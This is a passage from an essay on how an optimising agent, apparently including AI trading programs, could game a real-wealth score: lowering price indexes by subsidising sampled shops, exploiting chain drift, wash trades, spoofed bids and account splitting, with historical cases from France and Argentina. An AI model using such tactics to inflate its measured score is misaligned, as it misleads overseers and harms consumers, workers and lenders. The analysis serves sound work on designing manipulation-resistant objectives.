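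Keiding and Tvede (1999) raise a different problem in *Imperfect Competition and the Firm*. Under their assumptions, firms that maximise shareholders' real wealth reach an outcome that perfect competition could also have produced after some redistribution of income. People expect powerful firms to do more than redistribute income, so Keiding and Tvede suspect that the objective is missing something. Their result requires firms to have very flexible strategies, which the honey firm lacks. It has to charge everyone the same price, so it can't sell cheaply to its owners alone, and its price stays above cost unless the owners buy all the honey.

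### Can a measure of wealth be neutral?

Part of the appeal of wealth as an objective is that it seems to take no side about what is worth having. The price normalisation problem suggests an argument against this:

1. If an agent can move prices, a score that is hard to inflate has to measure how much of some reference bundle of goods the agent could buy.
2. For such an agent, different bundles rank some actions differently.
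3. Prices and quantities don't determine which bundle is the right one. Someone has to choose it because of what some people want or need.
4. A score based on that bundle therefore favours actions that suit those people over actions that suit others.

Choosing a unit that the agent can't influence, such as the wage in a distant country, would prevent it from raising its score by lowering the unit's value. But the score still wouldn't be neutral, because ignoring every good outside the unit is also a choice of bundle. If the honey producer can't affect the value of wheat, it still maximizes its score in wheat by charging 6, which leaves people who want honey worse off than at 4.47.

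The second step is true, but its scope is limited. Dierker and colleagues note that if one price lets the shareholders afford everything they could afford at another, and more, every reference bundle ranks the two prices the same way. In the honey example, a price of 5 brings in as much wheat as a price of 7, and honey is cheaper, so nobody who spends the profit on wheat, honey or both would choose 7. A neutral measure can therefore rule out many bad actions. But a competent optimiser will already have rejected these, and it still has to choose between 4.47 and 6, which different bundles rank differently.

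A bundle that contains everything people buy, in the proportions in which they buy it, gives more weight to the purchases of people with more money. A defender of neutrality might propose this bundle at the third step because nobody would have to judge what is worth having. But a billionaire's yacht would count for as much as the food of thousands of poor families, and an agent that made food more expensive and yachts cheaper might appear to have neither gained nor lost.

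John Rawls faced a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted to compare people's positions without judging their aims in life, so he compared their shares of *primary goods*, which are things that people want whatever else they want. These include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. But if one person has more income and another has more opportunities, somebody has to decide how much each counts. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that with more than one primary good, weighting them is in principle as hard as comparing people's happiness, a comparison Rawls had hoped to avoid.

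Rawls had partly anticipated this. He gave basic liberties priority over the other goods, so they didn't need a weight. He also needed an index only for the worst-off group, and proposed asking which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member to prefer. He admitted that this relied on intuitive estimates. His approach makes the problem much smaller, but only by explicitly choosing whose preferences count, which the designer of a wealth score could also do.

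Ronald Dworkin's essay *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) attacks wealth as an objective more directly. Its main target was the legal scholar Richard Posner, who had proposed that the law should maximise society's wealth, measured by what people would pay for things they do not own and what they would accept to give up things they do. Dworkin imagines that Derek would sell a book for $2 and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, social wealth rises by a dollar, but Dworkin denies that society is better off in any way. He then supposes that Derek is poor and ill, loves the book and would sell it only to buy medicine, while Amartya is rich and might read it some day. Social wealth still rises by a dollar, because the measure counts people's wants only by the money they would pay or accept.

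A defender of Posner can reply that Derek and Amartya could easily make a deal, so a sensible rule would require Amartya to buy the book. Posner also defended wealth as a means to other things. He argued that aiming at wealth encourages productive work and voluntary exchange, and that most people would have agreed to such a system in advance because they could expect to benefit. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that wealth has no value in itself, but it leaves open which goods to measure wealth in when a large agent raises the prices of some and lowers the prices of others.

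The best reply to the whole argument is that sensible bundles give almost the same ranking when an agent has little effect on prices. Willenbockel's figures suggest that most firms are in this position. Choosing a bundle that favours people who like honey over people who like wheat may also be harmless. Purchasing power would still serve nearly any purpose, so a score can favour some goods without favouring one way of life. The argument is strongest for an agent that is large in the markets for food, housing or energy, where the choice of bundle determines whose cost of living the score takes into account.

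Dierker and Grodal's rule can determine a bundle only because shareholders consume goods. A trading program doesn't buy honey for its own use. If it were the firm's only owner and kept its wealth in wheat, its own purchases would be zero, and under the rule it would charge 6, the full monopoly price. To get any other price, the designer would have to decide whose purchases to count.

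## Gaming the price index behind "real" wealth

Once the designer of a wealth score has decided whose purchases to count, someone has to track what those purchases cost. A price index does this. It is a weighted average of price changes, and dividing by it turns an amount of money into a "real" amount:

Real wealth score = W/P

Dividing wealth W by the price index P stops the agent from gaining through general inflation or a collapsing currency, but it also lets the agent raise its score by lowering P. A 1 per cent fall in P raises the score by about as much as a 1 per cent rise in W.

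### Three formulas

Suppose a household bought 10 loaves and 10 fish last year, at £1 each. This year a loaf costs £2 and a fish still costs £1, so the household buys 5 loaves and 15 fish. How much prices have risen depends on which year's basket the index uses.

| Index | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (last year's basket) | Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ | 30/20 = 1.50 |
| Paasche (this year's basket) | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ | 25/20 = 1.25 |
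| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | 1.37 |

Most official consumer price indexes resemble the Laspeyres formula, because statisticians know last year's spending sooner than this year's. Jany-Catrice (2021), in *Derrière les chiffres de l'inflation*, explains that the French statistics office, INSEE, still starts from the Laspeyres formula but has updated its weights every year since the 1970s. Crédoc (1961), a French consumption research centre, used the Paasche formula for its own price series and warned that these might move differently from the official ones.

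An agent can look up the weights of a Laspeyres index in advance but can't immediately change them. In a Paasche index, a price cut gets more weight if customers respond by buying more. If a loaf fell to 50p instead and the household bought 20 loaves and 5 fish, the Laspeyres index would fall to 0.75 and the Paasche index to 0.60.

### When a subsidy raises the score

Suppose an agent pays shops to cut the price of a good by a fraction d. If the good has weight w in the index, P falls by wd and the real score rises by about wdW. Let E be all consumer spending while the cut lasts. Consumers spend wE on this good, so the subsidy costs the agent dwE. The score rises if

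wdW > dwE, which simplifies to W > E

The size of the cut and the weight of the good both cancel out. If the compilers of the index check prices only in certain shops, with a share s of all sales, the agent needs to subsidise only those shops, and the condition becomes

W > sE

In a small country whose consumers spend $10 billion a month, an agent with $2 billion could lower the price index by 2 per cent for a month by funding a 20 per cent discount on a good with a 10 per cent weight. Discounting the good in every shop would cost $200 million and reduce the agent's measured real wealth. But if the index compilers visit shops with only 5 per cent of sales, the agent can limit the discount to those shops. The subsidy then costs $10 million, and the agent's measured real wealth rises by about $31 million even though it loses money, as with the honey sold below cost.

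The condition assumes that the index weights match what people spend, that shops pass on the whole subsidy, and that customers buy no more than before. The last assumption is the weakest. If shoppers notice the discount and sales of the good in the sampled shops quadruple, the subsidy costs $40 million and the gain disappears.

Timing also matters because E covers only the period of the cut. An agent scored once a year needs only one month of subsidy, while an agent scored every month has to keep paying. An index that records prices on one known day a month is much easier to move. In the small country, consumers spend about $330 million a day, so the agent could subsidise every shop for that day and still gain more than it spent. The French index measures average prices over the whole month, whereas the German one used prices from around the 15th, according to *L'expérience française des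 indices de prix à la consommation*, a history by Rempp, a senior INSEE official.

For a large country, E is very large. American consumers spend more than $1.5 trillion a month, so no private fortune is big enough to profit from subsidising every shop for a month. If the agent needs to subsidise only 1 per cent of sales, the threshold falls to roughly $15 billion, and many companies and some individuals have more than that.

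### Prices that rise and come back

A subsidy lowers the index only while it lasts. But some indexes do not return to their starting point when prices do, and an agent can exploit this with a temporary price change. This can happen with *chaining*, in which statisticians compare each month with the one before and multiply the results.

Suppose an index covers two goods. One price doubles and then returns to its old level, while the other stays the same.

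| Average of the two price ratios | Price doubles | Price returns | Chained result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 | (½ + 1)/2 = 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Harmonic | 2/(½ + 1) = 1.333 | 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667 | 0.889 |
| Geometric | √(2 × 1) = 1.414 | √(½ × 1) = 0.707 | 1 |

Statisticians call this error *chain drift*. An agent that controls one of the prices and knows that the index uses the harmonic mean can double that price and then restore it, ten times over. The index falls to 0.31, and real wealth more than triples even though every price is back where it began. Someone who receives index-linked payments would prefer the arithmetic mean because it drifts upwards.

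INSEE has used geometric means at the lowest level of its index since the early 2000s. Jany-Catrice says it made this change to account for shoppers switching to cheaper versions of a product, so protection against this kind of drift was a side benefit.

The geometric mean in the table gives each good the same weight. Drift can return, even under the Fisher formula, if the weights change with each week's sales. Suppose shoppers buy ten loaves at £1 each every week, and detergent goes on sale for one week.

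| Week | Price of detergent | Packets sold | Chained Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 | 10 | 1.000 |
| 2 | £0.50 | 40 | 0.671 |
| 3 | £1.00 | 2 | 0.905 |
| 4 | £1.00 | 10 | 0.905 |

Prices in week 4 are the same as in week 1, but the index is almost 10 per cent lower. The price cut got much more weight than the price rise because people stocked up at the low price and still had full cupboards when it went back up. If they had gone straight back to buying ten packets in week 3, the index would have returned to 1. An agent that owned the shop could buy the extra packets itself.

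Supermarkets' scanner data, which record every purchase at the till, contain many such weeks. De Haan and van der Grient (2011), in *Eliminating chain drift in price indexes based on scanner data*, attribute the drift to prices and quantities that bounce during sales. *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* measured how much the estimated price change in 19 supermarket categories depended on whether the data were grouped by week, month or quarter. The difference ranged from 0.28 to 29.73 per cent for a chained index of the better kind, such as Fisher's, and from 14.88 to 46,463.71 per cent for a cruder formula. Grouping by month did not eliminate the downward drift, and in some categories neither did grouping by quarter.

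These were ordinary promotions, and nobody was trying to move the index. The usual remedy is a *multilateral* index, which compares every pair of periods in a window and combines the results. For the four weeks of detergent sales, one common version gives 0.975 in week 3 and exactly 1 in week 4. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2023) say that such indexes can control sometimes massive drift, but that statisticians have many versions with different properties to choose from.

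Several statistical offices now use multilateral indexes for scanner data. *The use of supermarket scanner data in the Dutch CPI* (van der Grient and de Haan, 2010) describes an earlier step, in January 2010, when the Netherlands introduced a new method and increased the number of supermarket chains whose data it used from one to six.

### The French minimum wage

In March 1950 INSEE began publishing an index of 213 items, based on the spending of working-class and clerical families in Paris. Its statisticians published the items and their weights in great detail for transparency. In July 1952 a law tied the minimum wage to this index. The wage would rise automatically once prices had gone up by 5 per cent since the last adjustment, provided at least four months had passed (Gautié 2020, *Du SMIG au SMIC*).

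Governments then knew which prices to hold down. Rempp writes that they controlled the listed items much more strictly than other goods, and more in Paris than elsewhere. The French called this the *politique de l'indice*, or index policy, and it peaked from 1955 to 1957. A government that holds down a price by law doesn't even pay dwE, because the sellers bear the cost.

Under the 5 per cent trigger, small price changes could determine when the minimum wage rose. The Press' *Cost of Living in France* (1956) reported that the average French person spent 59 of every 1,000 francs on light and heat. At that weight, cutting the price of light and heat by 2 per cent would have brought a 5.1 per cent rise in the index back under the trigger and postponed a minimum wage rise of about 5 per cent.

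In 1957 the government lowered the trigger to 2 per cent but also introduced a separate index of 179 items, used only for the minimum wage. The government chose the items, and INSEE only collected the prices and calculated the index. For this index, its collectors had to follow a "good housewife" rule and record the cheapest product in each neighbourhood. During a campaign against inflation in 1963, the government influenced the prices of 90 of the 179 items. INSEE's statisticians had disliked the index from the start, and the general index replaced it in 1966.

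It is hard to say how much workers lost. The policy didn't stop wage rises altogether, since IPP's *Salaire minimum garanti* lists three increases between August 1957 and June 1958, which together raised the minimum wage by almost 12 per cent. *L'État et les salaires depuis 1945* (2024), published by the French labour ministry's history committee (CHATEFP), reports that the minimum wage strictly followed the price index after October 1954, so its purchasing power stagnated. Gautié calculates that from 1951 to 1967 the minimum wage gained 25 per cent in real terms while the average wage gained 103 per cent.

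Most of that gap would have appeared with an honest index too, because indexing to prices gives workers no share in rising productivity. Gautié says the 179-item index rose more slowly than the general one, but that governments made up the difference in some years of the 1960s by adding small increases of their own. Rempp thought the bias in INSEE's main index was much smaller than people first believed, but he had a stake in the index's reputation. Rouchet, who also wrote about the index's history, points out that Rempp directed its 1970 revision and tells the story from that point of view.

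### Argentina, 2007–15

Inflation in Argentina passed 12 per cent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. In January 2007 the government took over the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10 per cent that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30 per cent.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, tested the official figures with software that recorded every price on supermarket websites each day from October 2007 to March 2011. He combined these prices with the official weights for food, drink and household goods, and compared the result with the official index for the same categories.

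| Average annual inflation | Online | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The method also matched the official averages in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, online prices more than doubled over the period, while the official index rose by 35 per cent. A fortune that doubled in pesos over those years would therefore have grown by 48 per cent in real terms on official figures, but it would have bought slightly less at the supermarket.

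Cavallo tested innocent explanations for the gap. It remained when he used a second supermarket with richer customers, and when he used a basket of 45 basic foods matched to an official one. He also tested whether the official index might contain only price-controlled goods, which the supermarket's website labelled. Each control lasted a few weeks, and the shop then raised the price faster than usual, so the 597 controlled products had about the same average inflation as everything else.

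An index built from one third of each day's online inflation fits the official series very closely. Cavallo infers that someone probably altered the final total, which only a handful of people saw, instead of changing thousands of individual prices. This is a plausible guess, not direct evidence of how they did it.

A false price index also distorts poverty and growth figures. Cavallo estimates that 25.9 per cent of Argentines were poor in early 2011, compared with 9.9 per cent in the official statistics. Economic growth in the year to March 2011 would have been 0.5 per cent instead of 10 per cent if the official calculation had used his price index.

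The government had money at stake because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index. Over these three and a half years, the adjusted value of a 100-peso bond would have risen to about 135 pesos on the official figures and more than 200 on the online ones. Cavallo mentions the bonds as one possible motive, but thinks it more likely that the government wanted to hide what it thought was a brief rise in inflation, and then found it harder and harder to admit the truth. The government raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent in both 2011 and 2012, which fits his figures much better than its own.

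Unofficial measures can become targets too. The Economist compares currencies using the price of a Big Mac, and around 2011 journalists noticed that McDonald's was selling it in Argentina for much less than its similar burgers. Many suspected that the government had pressured the company, but this was not confirmed.

### New versions and new goods

A price index should compare the price of the same product at two dates, but products constantly disappear. Suppose a £600 phone replaces a £500 model. If the statistician decides that the new phone is £100 better, the index doesn't change, but if it is judged no better, the index records a 20 per cent rise in the price of phones. The economist François Geerolf writes that the value of the improvement can't be observed, though he also rejects the view that statisticians should ignore quality.

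An agent that sells consumer goods can use this to raise W without raising P. For example, it can withdraw a £1 soap and relaunch it at £1.20 with a new scent and barcode. An index that compares only prices with matching barcodes misses the increase. Cavallo's online index had this weakness, since it made no quality adjustments and counted a new product only from its second day. But the weakness would usually make the index understate inflation, so it can't explain why his figures for Argentina were so much higher than the official ones.

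A manufacturer can also game the index with a new product by launching a gadget at £1,000, waiting for it to enter the basket and then cutting the price to £500. The cut will not have much effect unless the gadget first sells well enough at £1,000 to get a substantial weight.

Even honest experts disagree substantially about how much quality has improved. In 1996 a commission led by the American economist Michael Boskin concluded that the US index overstated inflation by more than one percentage point a year, partly because it missed improvements in quality. Over 20 years, a difference of one point a year changes measured real wealth by about 22 per cent. Jany-Catrice points out that American pensions and benefits rose with the index, so a lower figure would save the government a lot of money, and that Boskin chose economists who already believed inflation was overstated. French statisticians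 at the time firmly rejected the finding for France. The commission may still have been right, but an agent could gain a lot by choosing its own experts.

### Secrecy, breadth and outside checks

After its experience in the 1950s, INSEE stopped publishing the exact list of items, and according to Jany-Catrice it still keeps the list secret. An agent that doesn't know which shops and products count has to subsidise all of them, which raises s to 1. Argentina's government seems to have understood this. A timeline in Cavallo (2021), in *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, shows that it tried to identify the shops in INDEC's sample before it took over the institute.

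Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the index, which matters most when its compilers are dishonest. A patient optimiser might still get around the secrecy by changing prices in a few shops at a time and watching whether the published figures for that type of good move. Rounding and a large sample would make this slow. INSEE collects about 390,000 prices a month, and since 2020 it has received millions more from supermarket tills.

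Defining items more broadly also makes an index harder to manipulate. The 213-item index represented wine with a single kind of bottled red table wine of 10 per cent alcohol. If that kind made up a tenth of wine sales, someone could move the wine component by subsidising only that tenth, as if s were 0.1. INSEE later replaced it with "ordinary wine", which let its collectors price white and stronger wines too. In 1962 it extended the index from Paris to all French towns.

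Such changes can meet resistance. By 1966 INSEE had noticed that doctors' fees for consultations in their surgeries, which were in the index, had risen little, while their fees for home visits, which were not, kept rising. Replacing "medical consultation" with "medical services" in the index took months of negotiation, which went as high as the finance minister.

None of this protects an index whose compilers work for the party it measures, as in Argentina. Independent price collection can at least reveal the problem. Cavallo ran his software from abroad, where the government couldn't interfere, while economists inside the country received letters in February 2011 threatening them with fines and prison if they kept publishing their own inflation figures. According to VoxEU, his project follows the usual sampling principles, favouring large retailers that sell both online and in shops, and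 categories with official spending weights.

An outside compiler can have a stake in the result too. In the early 1970s the CGT, a French trade union confederation, created its own price index with help from union members who worked at INSEE. The index gave housing more weight than the official one did and made no adjustment for quality improvements. It showed inflation 4 to 6 percentage points a year above the official figure. The CGT used it to negotiate higher wages where the union was strong, notably in metalworking.

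## Counting only what a sale would bring in

Dividing by a sound price index corrects the unit of account, but W still counts every holding at its mark. A designer could replace the marks with *realisable value*, the cash that selling the whole holding would probably raise. Doing so would have exposed the manipulation by the agent that held a million shares and bought 100,000 more, because the purchase added $1.05 million to its marked wealth but nothing to what a complete sale would bring in. But someone has to estimate realisable value, since nobody can sell everything at the end of each quarter to measure it.

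### A formula for the fall in price

Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, estimate realisable value from a regularity called the *square-root law*:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

I is the fraction by which the price has fallen when the last share sells. Q is the number of shares in the holding, V is the number that trade on a normal day, and σ is the daily volatility, or the typical size of a day's price change. Y is a constant of around 1. Because of the square root, selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far.

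The law also holds partway through the sale, so the first shares sell near the full price and the last ones at the worst. The average fall over the whole sale is two thirds of I. With p₀ as the price before the sale,

Realisable value = p₀Q(1 − ⅔I)

Suppose a holding marked at $100 million equals 25 days' trading volume, the stock's daily volatility is 2 per cent, and Y is 1. Then I is 2 per cent times the square root of 25, or 10 per cent, and selling the whole holding would raise about $93.3 million.

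Caccioli and colleagues warn that the formula holds only under three conditions. The seller should account for no more than about 20 per cent of daily volume, because selling faster than new buyers arrive makes the price fall much further. At that pace, 25 days' volume takes 125 trading days to sell, or about half a year. The sale must also not take too long, because earlier sales eventually stop influencing how the price responds to later ones, whose effects then simply add up. Finally, the value of I should stay below about 20 per cent, which here means a holding of at most 100 days' volume.

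Max Fosh's company is far outside these limits. One share had traded, and he held nearly ten billion. Even with a volatility of 2 per cent, the formula gives a price fall of 200,000 per cent. A designer needs a separate rule for such cases, and the obvious one is to count the holding as zero.

### How good is the square-root law?

The best evidence comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which uses data on every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Sato and Kanazawa estimated the price impact exponent separately for 2,299 stock samples, counting a stock as a new sample after the exchange updated its system in 2015. The average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 (a square root) after they corrected for a small bias in their method. The estimates varied between stocks about as much as they would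 by chance alone.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found an exponent of 0.50 for Apple, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This evidence is weaker because it covers only one stock and because Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged to the same large order.

The size of Y is less certain than the exponent. Sato and Kanazawa's average was 0.84, while Vasaikar got 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for his guesswork. Over that range, the discount on the $100 million holding would be between 2.3 and 5.6 per cent, instead of 6.7. In their own illustration, Caccioli and colleagues put the impact of selling 5 per cent of a typical company at about 6 per cent and say they used a Y of 0.5, but that value gives about 3 per cent.

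Nearly all the evidence for the square-root law comes from orders much smaller than the holdings that matter here. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, call the law one of the most robust regularities in the study of markets, but note that researchers typically observe it for orders of up to about a tenth of a day's volume. A holding of 25 days' volume is 250 times that size. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the law from the fact that price changes are hard to predict, and expects major deviations from it once a trader has caused a typical stock to be mispriced by 0.5 to 2 per cent.

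The proceeds depend heavily on how much the price recovers between one day's selling and the next. Selling a fifth of a day's volume should lower the price by about 0.9 per cent. If that effect vanished every night, the 125-day sale would raise more than 99 per cent of the mark. If it never faded and each day's selling lowered the price by a further 0.9 per cent, the price would fall by two thirds and the sale would raise about 60 per cent of the mark. The formula's 93 per cent is a sensible guess within this wide range.

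Nobody has settled why the law holds, so it is harder to say when it doesn't apply. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence from Tokyo that the effect is mechanical, which would mean that a forced sale lowers the price even if the seller knows nothing bad about the company. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) argues that the law holds only when traders split up their orders and others steadily supply new ones. A thinly traded token like MNGO may not attract that steady supply.

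### When a borrower cannot sell

The discount matters most to owners who have borrowed. Their *leverage*, now written λ, is the marked value of their assets divided by their own money in them. An owner with $100 million of assets and leverage of 10 has put in $10 million and borrowed $90 million.

The owner's own money is a fraction 1/λ of the assets, and selling everything loses a fraction ⅔I. The sale can't repay the debt if the loss is larger than the owner's money:

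⅔I > 1/λ, which simplifies to λI > 1.5

With I at 10 per cent, the critical leverage is 15. If the owner of the $100 million holding owes $94 million, the accounts show $6 million of the owner's own money and a leverage of almost 17. Even if nothing else goes wrong, selling the whole holding raises only $93.3 million, so the owner loses the full $6 million and the lenders are about $0.7 million short.

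Selling a little at a time doesn't help at first. At a leverage of 9, selling 1 per cent of this holding lowers the price by 1 per cent. Because that fall applies to the 99 per cent still unsold, leverage rises to about 9.7. Caccioli and colleagues show that if I is 15 per cent, leverage more than doubles from 9 before falling, so a nervous lender might seize the assets partway through a sale that would have repaid the debt.

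They estimate a critical leverage of about 300 for a day's volume of German government bond futures. For ten days' volume, it is about 17 for Apple shares and 11 for shares in the holiday company Club Med. It is about 7.5 for credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, though this figure rests on a rough guess about trading. By comparison, they put the leverage of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management at 50 to 100 in 1998, and that of Lehman Brothers and other investment banks at 30 to 40 in 2008. These firms held many different assets, so the comparison is loose.

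The owner can't see this danger in mark-to-market values while still buying, because each purchase raises those values and so lowers measured leverage. Leverage calculated from realisable value rises quickly as the holding grows, so the owner can see the danger in time to stop.

### Letting the value depend on the need for cash

Most owners never have to sell everything. In 2008 Carlo Acerbi and Giacomo Scandolo proposed valuing assets according to how much cash the owner must be able to raise. Scandolo and Acerbi (2011) explain in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures* that the owner sells just enough to raise that cash, choosing assets to minimise the loss, and counts the rest at the highest current bid.

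Tian (2009), in *Market Liquidity Risk and Market Risk Measurement*, gives an example in which an owner holds 1,000 units each of two assets, both priced at 1. As the owner sells, one asset's price falls ten times as fast as the other's.

| Cash the owner must raise | Value of the holdings |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,995.4 |
| As much as possible | 1,946.6 |

To raise 1,000, the owner does best by selling about 913 units of the more liquid asset and 91 of the other. Each further unit of cash requires selling more, because the owner sells at lower and lower prices.

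Scandolo and Acerbi also priced a portfolio of 36 American stocks using the bids and offers from a single day. Selling immediately would have cost 0.2 per cent of a $1 million portfolio, but 11.2 per cent at $100 million and 14.8 per cent at $1 billion. Selling gradually would probably have cost less, since new bids keep arriving.

Under this approach, two investors' identical holdings can be valued differently, which is reasonable if one is a pension fund and the other is a hedge fund that faces withdrawals tomorrow. But an optimising agent that can declare its own need for cash will declare none, because every holding is then valued at its mark, which raises the agent's score. The designer would have to set the cash need instead, for example at the agent's debts due within a year plus a fixed fraction of its assets.

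### Accountants forbid the discount and bank regulators require it

Accounting rules do not let companies report quoted assets at realisable value. Under IFRS 13, the IFRS Foundation's standard on fair value, a company must multiply the quoted price by the quantity it holds, even if the market's normal daily volume could not absorb the holding. IFRS 13 and the American standard, ASC 820, both forbid a discount for the size of the holding, which accountants call a *blockage factor*.

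The reason is that the size of a holding is a fact about the holder, not the asset, so two funds that own the same share should report the same price for it. A discount would also depend on how quickly the owner planned to sell, which the owner could change at will. This is a good argument for published accounts, because their readers want to compare companies and can apply their own discount if they know how much each company holds.

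Price times quantity can also be too low, since acquirers often pay extra for control of a company. In 2013 the IASB, the board that writes these standards, tentatively decided to value investments made up of quoted shares this way, according to its *Portfolio exception*. Hovhannisyan's *Proposed Amendments to IFRS 13* describes the board's formal proposal the next year, under which companies would have valued a stake in an unlisted subsidiary as a single investment but a stake in a listed one share by share. Two otherwise identical subsidiaries could then have had quite different values because only one was listed.

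EU bank regulators want to know what a bank could get for everything it holds, because its capital has to absorb losses, perhaps in a crisis when the bank must sell. The EBA's *Final amending RTS on prudent valuation* (2020) defines *prudent value* as the value at which a bank is 90 per cent confident that it can exit a position.

Under the rule for large holdings in *Core approach for the determination of AVAs*, the British copy of the EU text, a bank first identifies its concentrated positions. If there is no market price for a position of that size, the bank estimates how long a prudent exit would take. If it would take more than ten days, the bank calculates an adjustment from the volatility of prices and spreads and from the effect of its own selling. The bank still reports the position at full value in its published accounts, but subtracts the adjustment from its regulatory capital.

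One bank asked the EBA whether it could subtract the amount it could sell within the ten-day limit before calculating the adjustment. For a position that takes 12 days to sell, that would exclude five sixths of the quantity from the adjustment.

### How an optimiser would raise the estimate

An agent scored on realisable value has an incentive to manipulate any input to the estimate, starting with p₀, today's price. If the $100 million holding equals 25 days' volume, $4 million of the stock trades each day. If the agent buys another $160,000 worth just before the test, the price rises by 0.4 per cent under the square-root law. Marked wealth then rises by about $400,000, and the formula's estimate of realisable value by about $357,000. The formula is supposed to prevent this manipulation, but it removes only about a tenth of the gain.

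The $357,000 is real only if the higher price lasts through a sale that takes half a year. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2019) covers more than eight million large orders in American shares. On average, an order's effect on the price fell to about two thirds of its peak by the end of the day, and to about a third after some 50 days. Some of the remaining effect may reflect traders who were right about the company. Bouchaud and colleagues put the lasting effect of uninformed trades close to zero. The best fix is to average p₀ over several months too, though the score would then be slow to register real gains and losses.

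Inflating V is just as effective. If the agent quadruples the reported volume with wash trades, its holding falls from 25 days' volume to 6.25, and the discount falls from 6.7 to 3.3 per cent. On the unregulated crypto exchanges where Cong and colleagues judged 77.5 per cent of volume to be fake, a holding of 25 days' reported volume would be 111 days' genuine volume, and I would be 21 per cent instead of 10. The agent could also trade with itself at a steady price to lower the measured σ.

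Caccioli and colleagues recommend measuring σ and V over about six months and leaving out the last week. They wanted to prevent panics in which a jump in volatility lowers every valuation and pushes owners to sell. The same rule makes fake volume more expensive. With a window of 125 trading days, quadrupling the volume for five of them cuts the discount only from 6.7 to 6.3 per cent. But an agent that pays no trading fees can fake volume for the whole six months, so the designer would also have to exclude trades between linked accounts.

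An owner can reduce the discount even more easily by splitting the holding among accounts. With 25 accounts, each holding one day's trading volume, the discount is 1.3 per cent instead of 6.7. As with limits on position size, the calculation has to apply to each owner's total holding rather than to each account.

If a designer measures realisable value from actual bids, as Scandolo and Acerbi do, a friend of the agent can inflate it by posting bids for enormous quantities just below the market price on the test date and cancelling them an hour later. Choosing the date at random helps, because the friend then has to leave the bids up for months and may have to honour them.

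Better still, the designer could make the agent sell part of the holding on the chosen day. The sale has to take place on an open market, where strangers can sell to the same bidder, because a private sale to the friend would be just another wash trade. If the shares are worth $6 and the friend bids $10, other owners will rush to sell at that price. The friend would lose $2 million by buying 500,000 shares from them.

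Test sales can expose a price that is far too high, but they measure the discount poorly. Selling one day's volume out of the agent's 25 days' volume should lower the price by 2 per cent. If the agent sells at a fifth of daily volume, the test takes five days, and in that time the price typically moves by about 4.5 per cent for other reasons. Repeating the test 20 times would reduce the error to about one percentage point, but would mean selling 20 of the 25 days' volume. A designer with many agents to score could pool their results.

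Other owners are a problem even when they are honest. If ten investors each hold 25 days' volume, each can truthfully report 93 per cent of the mark, assuming the others don't sell. If all ten sell together, they must sell 250 days' volume, and the formula, already outside its valid range, gives 79 per cent. For an agent that owns a large part of an economy, there may be no buyers with enough cash at any price. The designer could assume that similar owners sell at the same time, as they tend to in a crisis, or go back to measuring only how much cash the agent could raise for a specific need.

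### What it stops and what it costs

| Method | Effect of scoring on realisable value |
|---|---|
| Buying to lift one's own marks | Stops most of it if the price is a long average |
| Moving a reference price | None, because the payout is cash |
| Cornering a market | Removes the gain on what the agent couldn't sell at the peak, but not the cash from short sellers |
| Destroying supply | None, and burning stock can score higher than hoarding it |
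| Wash trades and model-based marks | Stops them if strangers have to buy, but the formula alone accepts a false price |
| Choosing or cheapening the unit | None |
| Lowering the price index | None |

Scarcity gets through because real buyers pay the higher price, and a cheaper unit does because realisable value is still a sum of money.

This protection also puts honest owners at a disadvantage. An investor who builds up the 25-day holding pays, on average, about 6.7 per cent above the starting price. If the price then returns to its starting level, the new score values the holding at 6.7 per cent below that level. The investor appears to have lost 13 per cent before the investment has earned anything, so an agent scored once a year would turn down a sound investment with an expected return of 10 per cent.

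Counting only sale proceeds undervalues an asset even more when it is useful only to its owner. Suppose a factory pays $10 million for a custom-built press that saves $3 million a year, but a scrap dealer would pay only $1 million for it. The purchase lowers the factory's score by $9 million on the first day, and the savings take three years to make that up. The designer could instead count what a buyer would pay for the whole factory as a working business, which would include the savings. But that would be another model-based mark, and the manager would choose the discount rate.

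## Self-declared values with a duty to sell

A scrap dealer's offer undervalues the factory's custom-built press, and a valuation model lets the manager choose the result. Another approach lets the manager name any price for the press, but the factory must pay a yearly charge on that price and sell the press to anyone who offers that much. Naming $50 million would increase the charge, while naming only $1 million could let a competitor buy a press that saves the factory $3 million a year.

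This rule is called *self-assessed valuation*. The law professor Eric Posner points out in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* that nobody will value their house at one cent if a stranger can then buy it for one cent.

### Athens, the Sound and the racecourse

In classical Athens, rich citizens had to pay for public services such as fitting out a warship. A man given such a duty who thought someone else was richer could challenge him to take it over or exchange estates, a procedure called *antidosis*. A man who was poorer than his challenger should have welcomed the exchange. If the challenged man refused both, a court decided who had to pay. Historians doubt that many estates changed hands. In one surviving speech, the challenger complains that his opponent, Phaenippus, shrank the estate on offer by breaking the seals on his own barns and carrying off grain.

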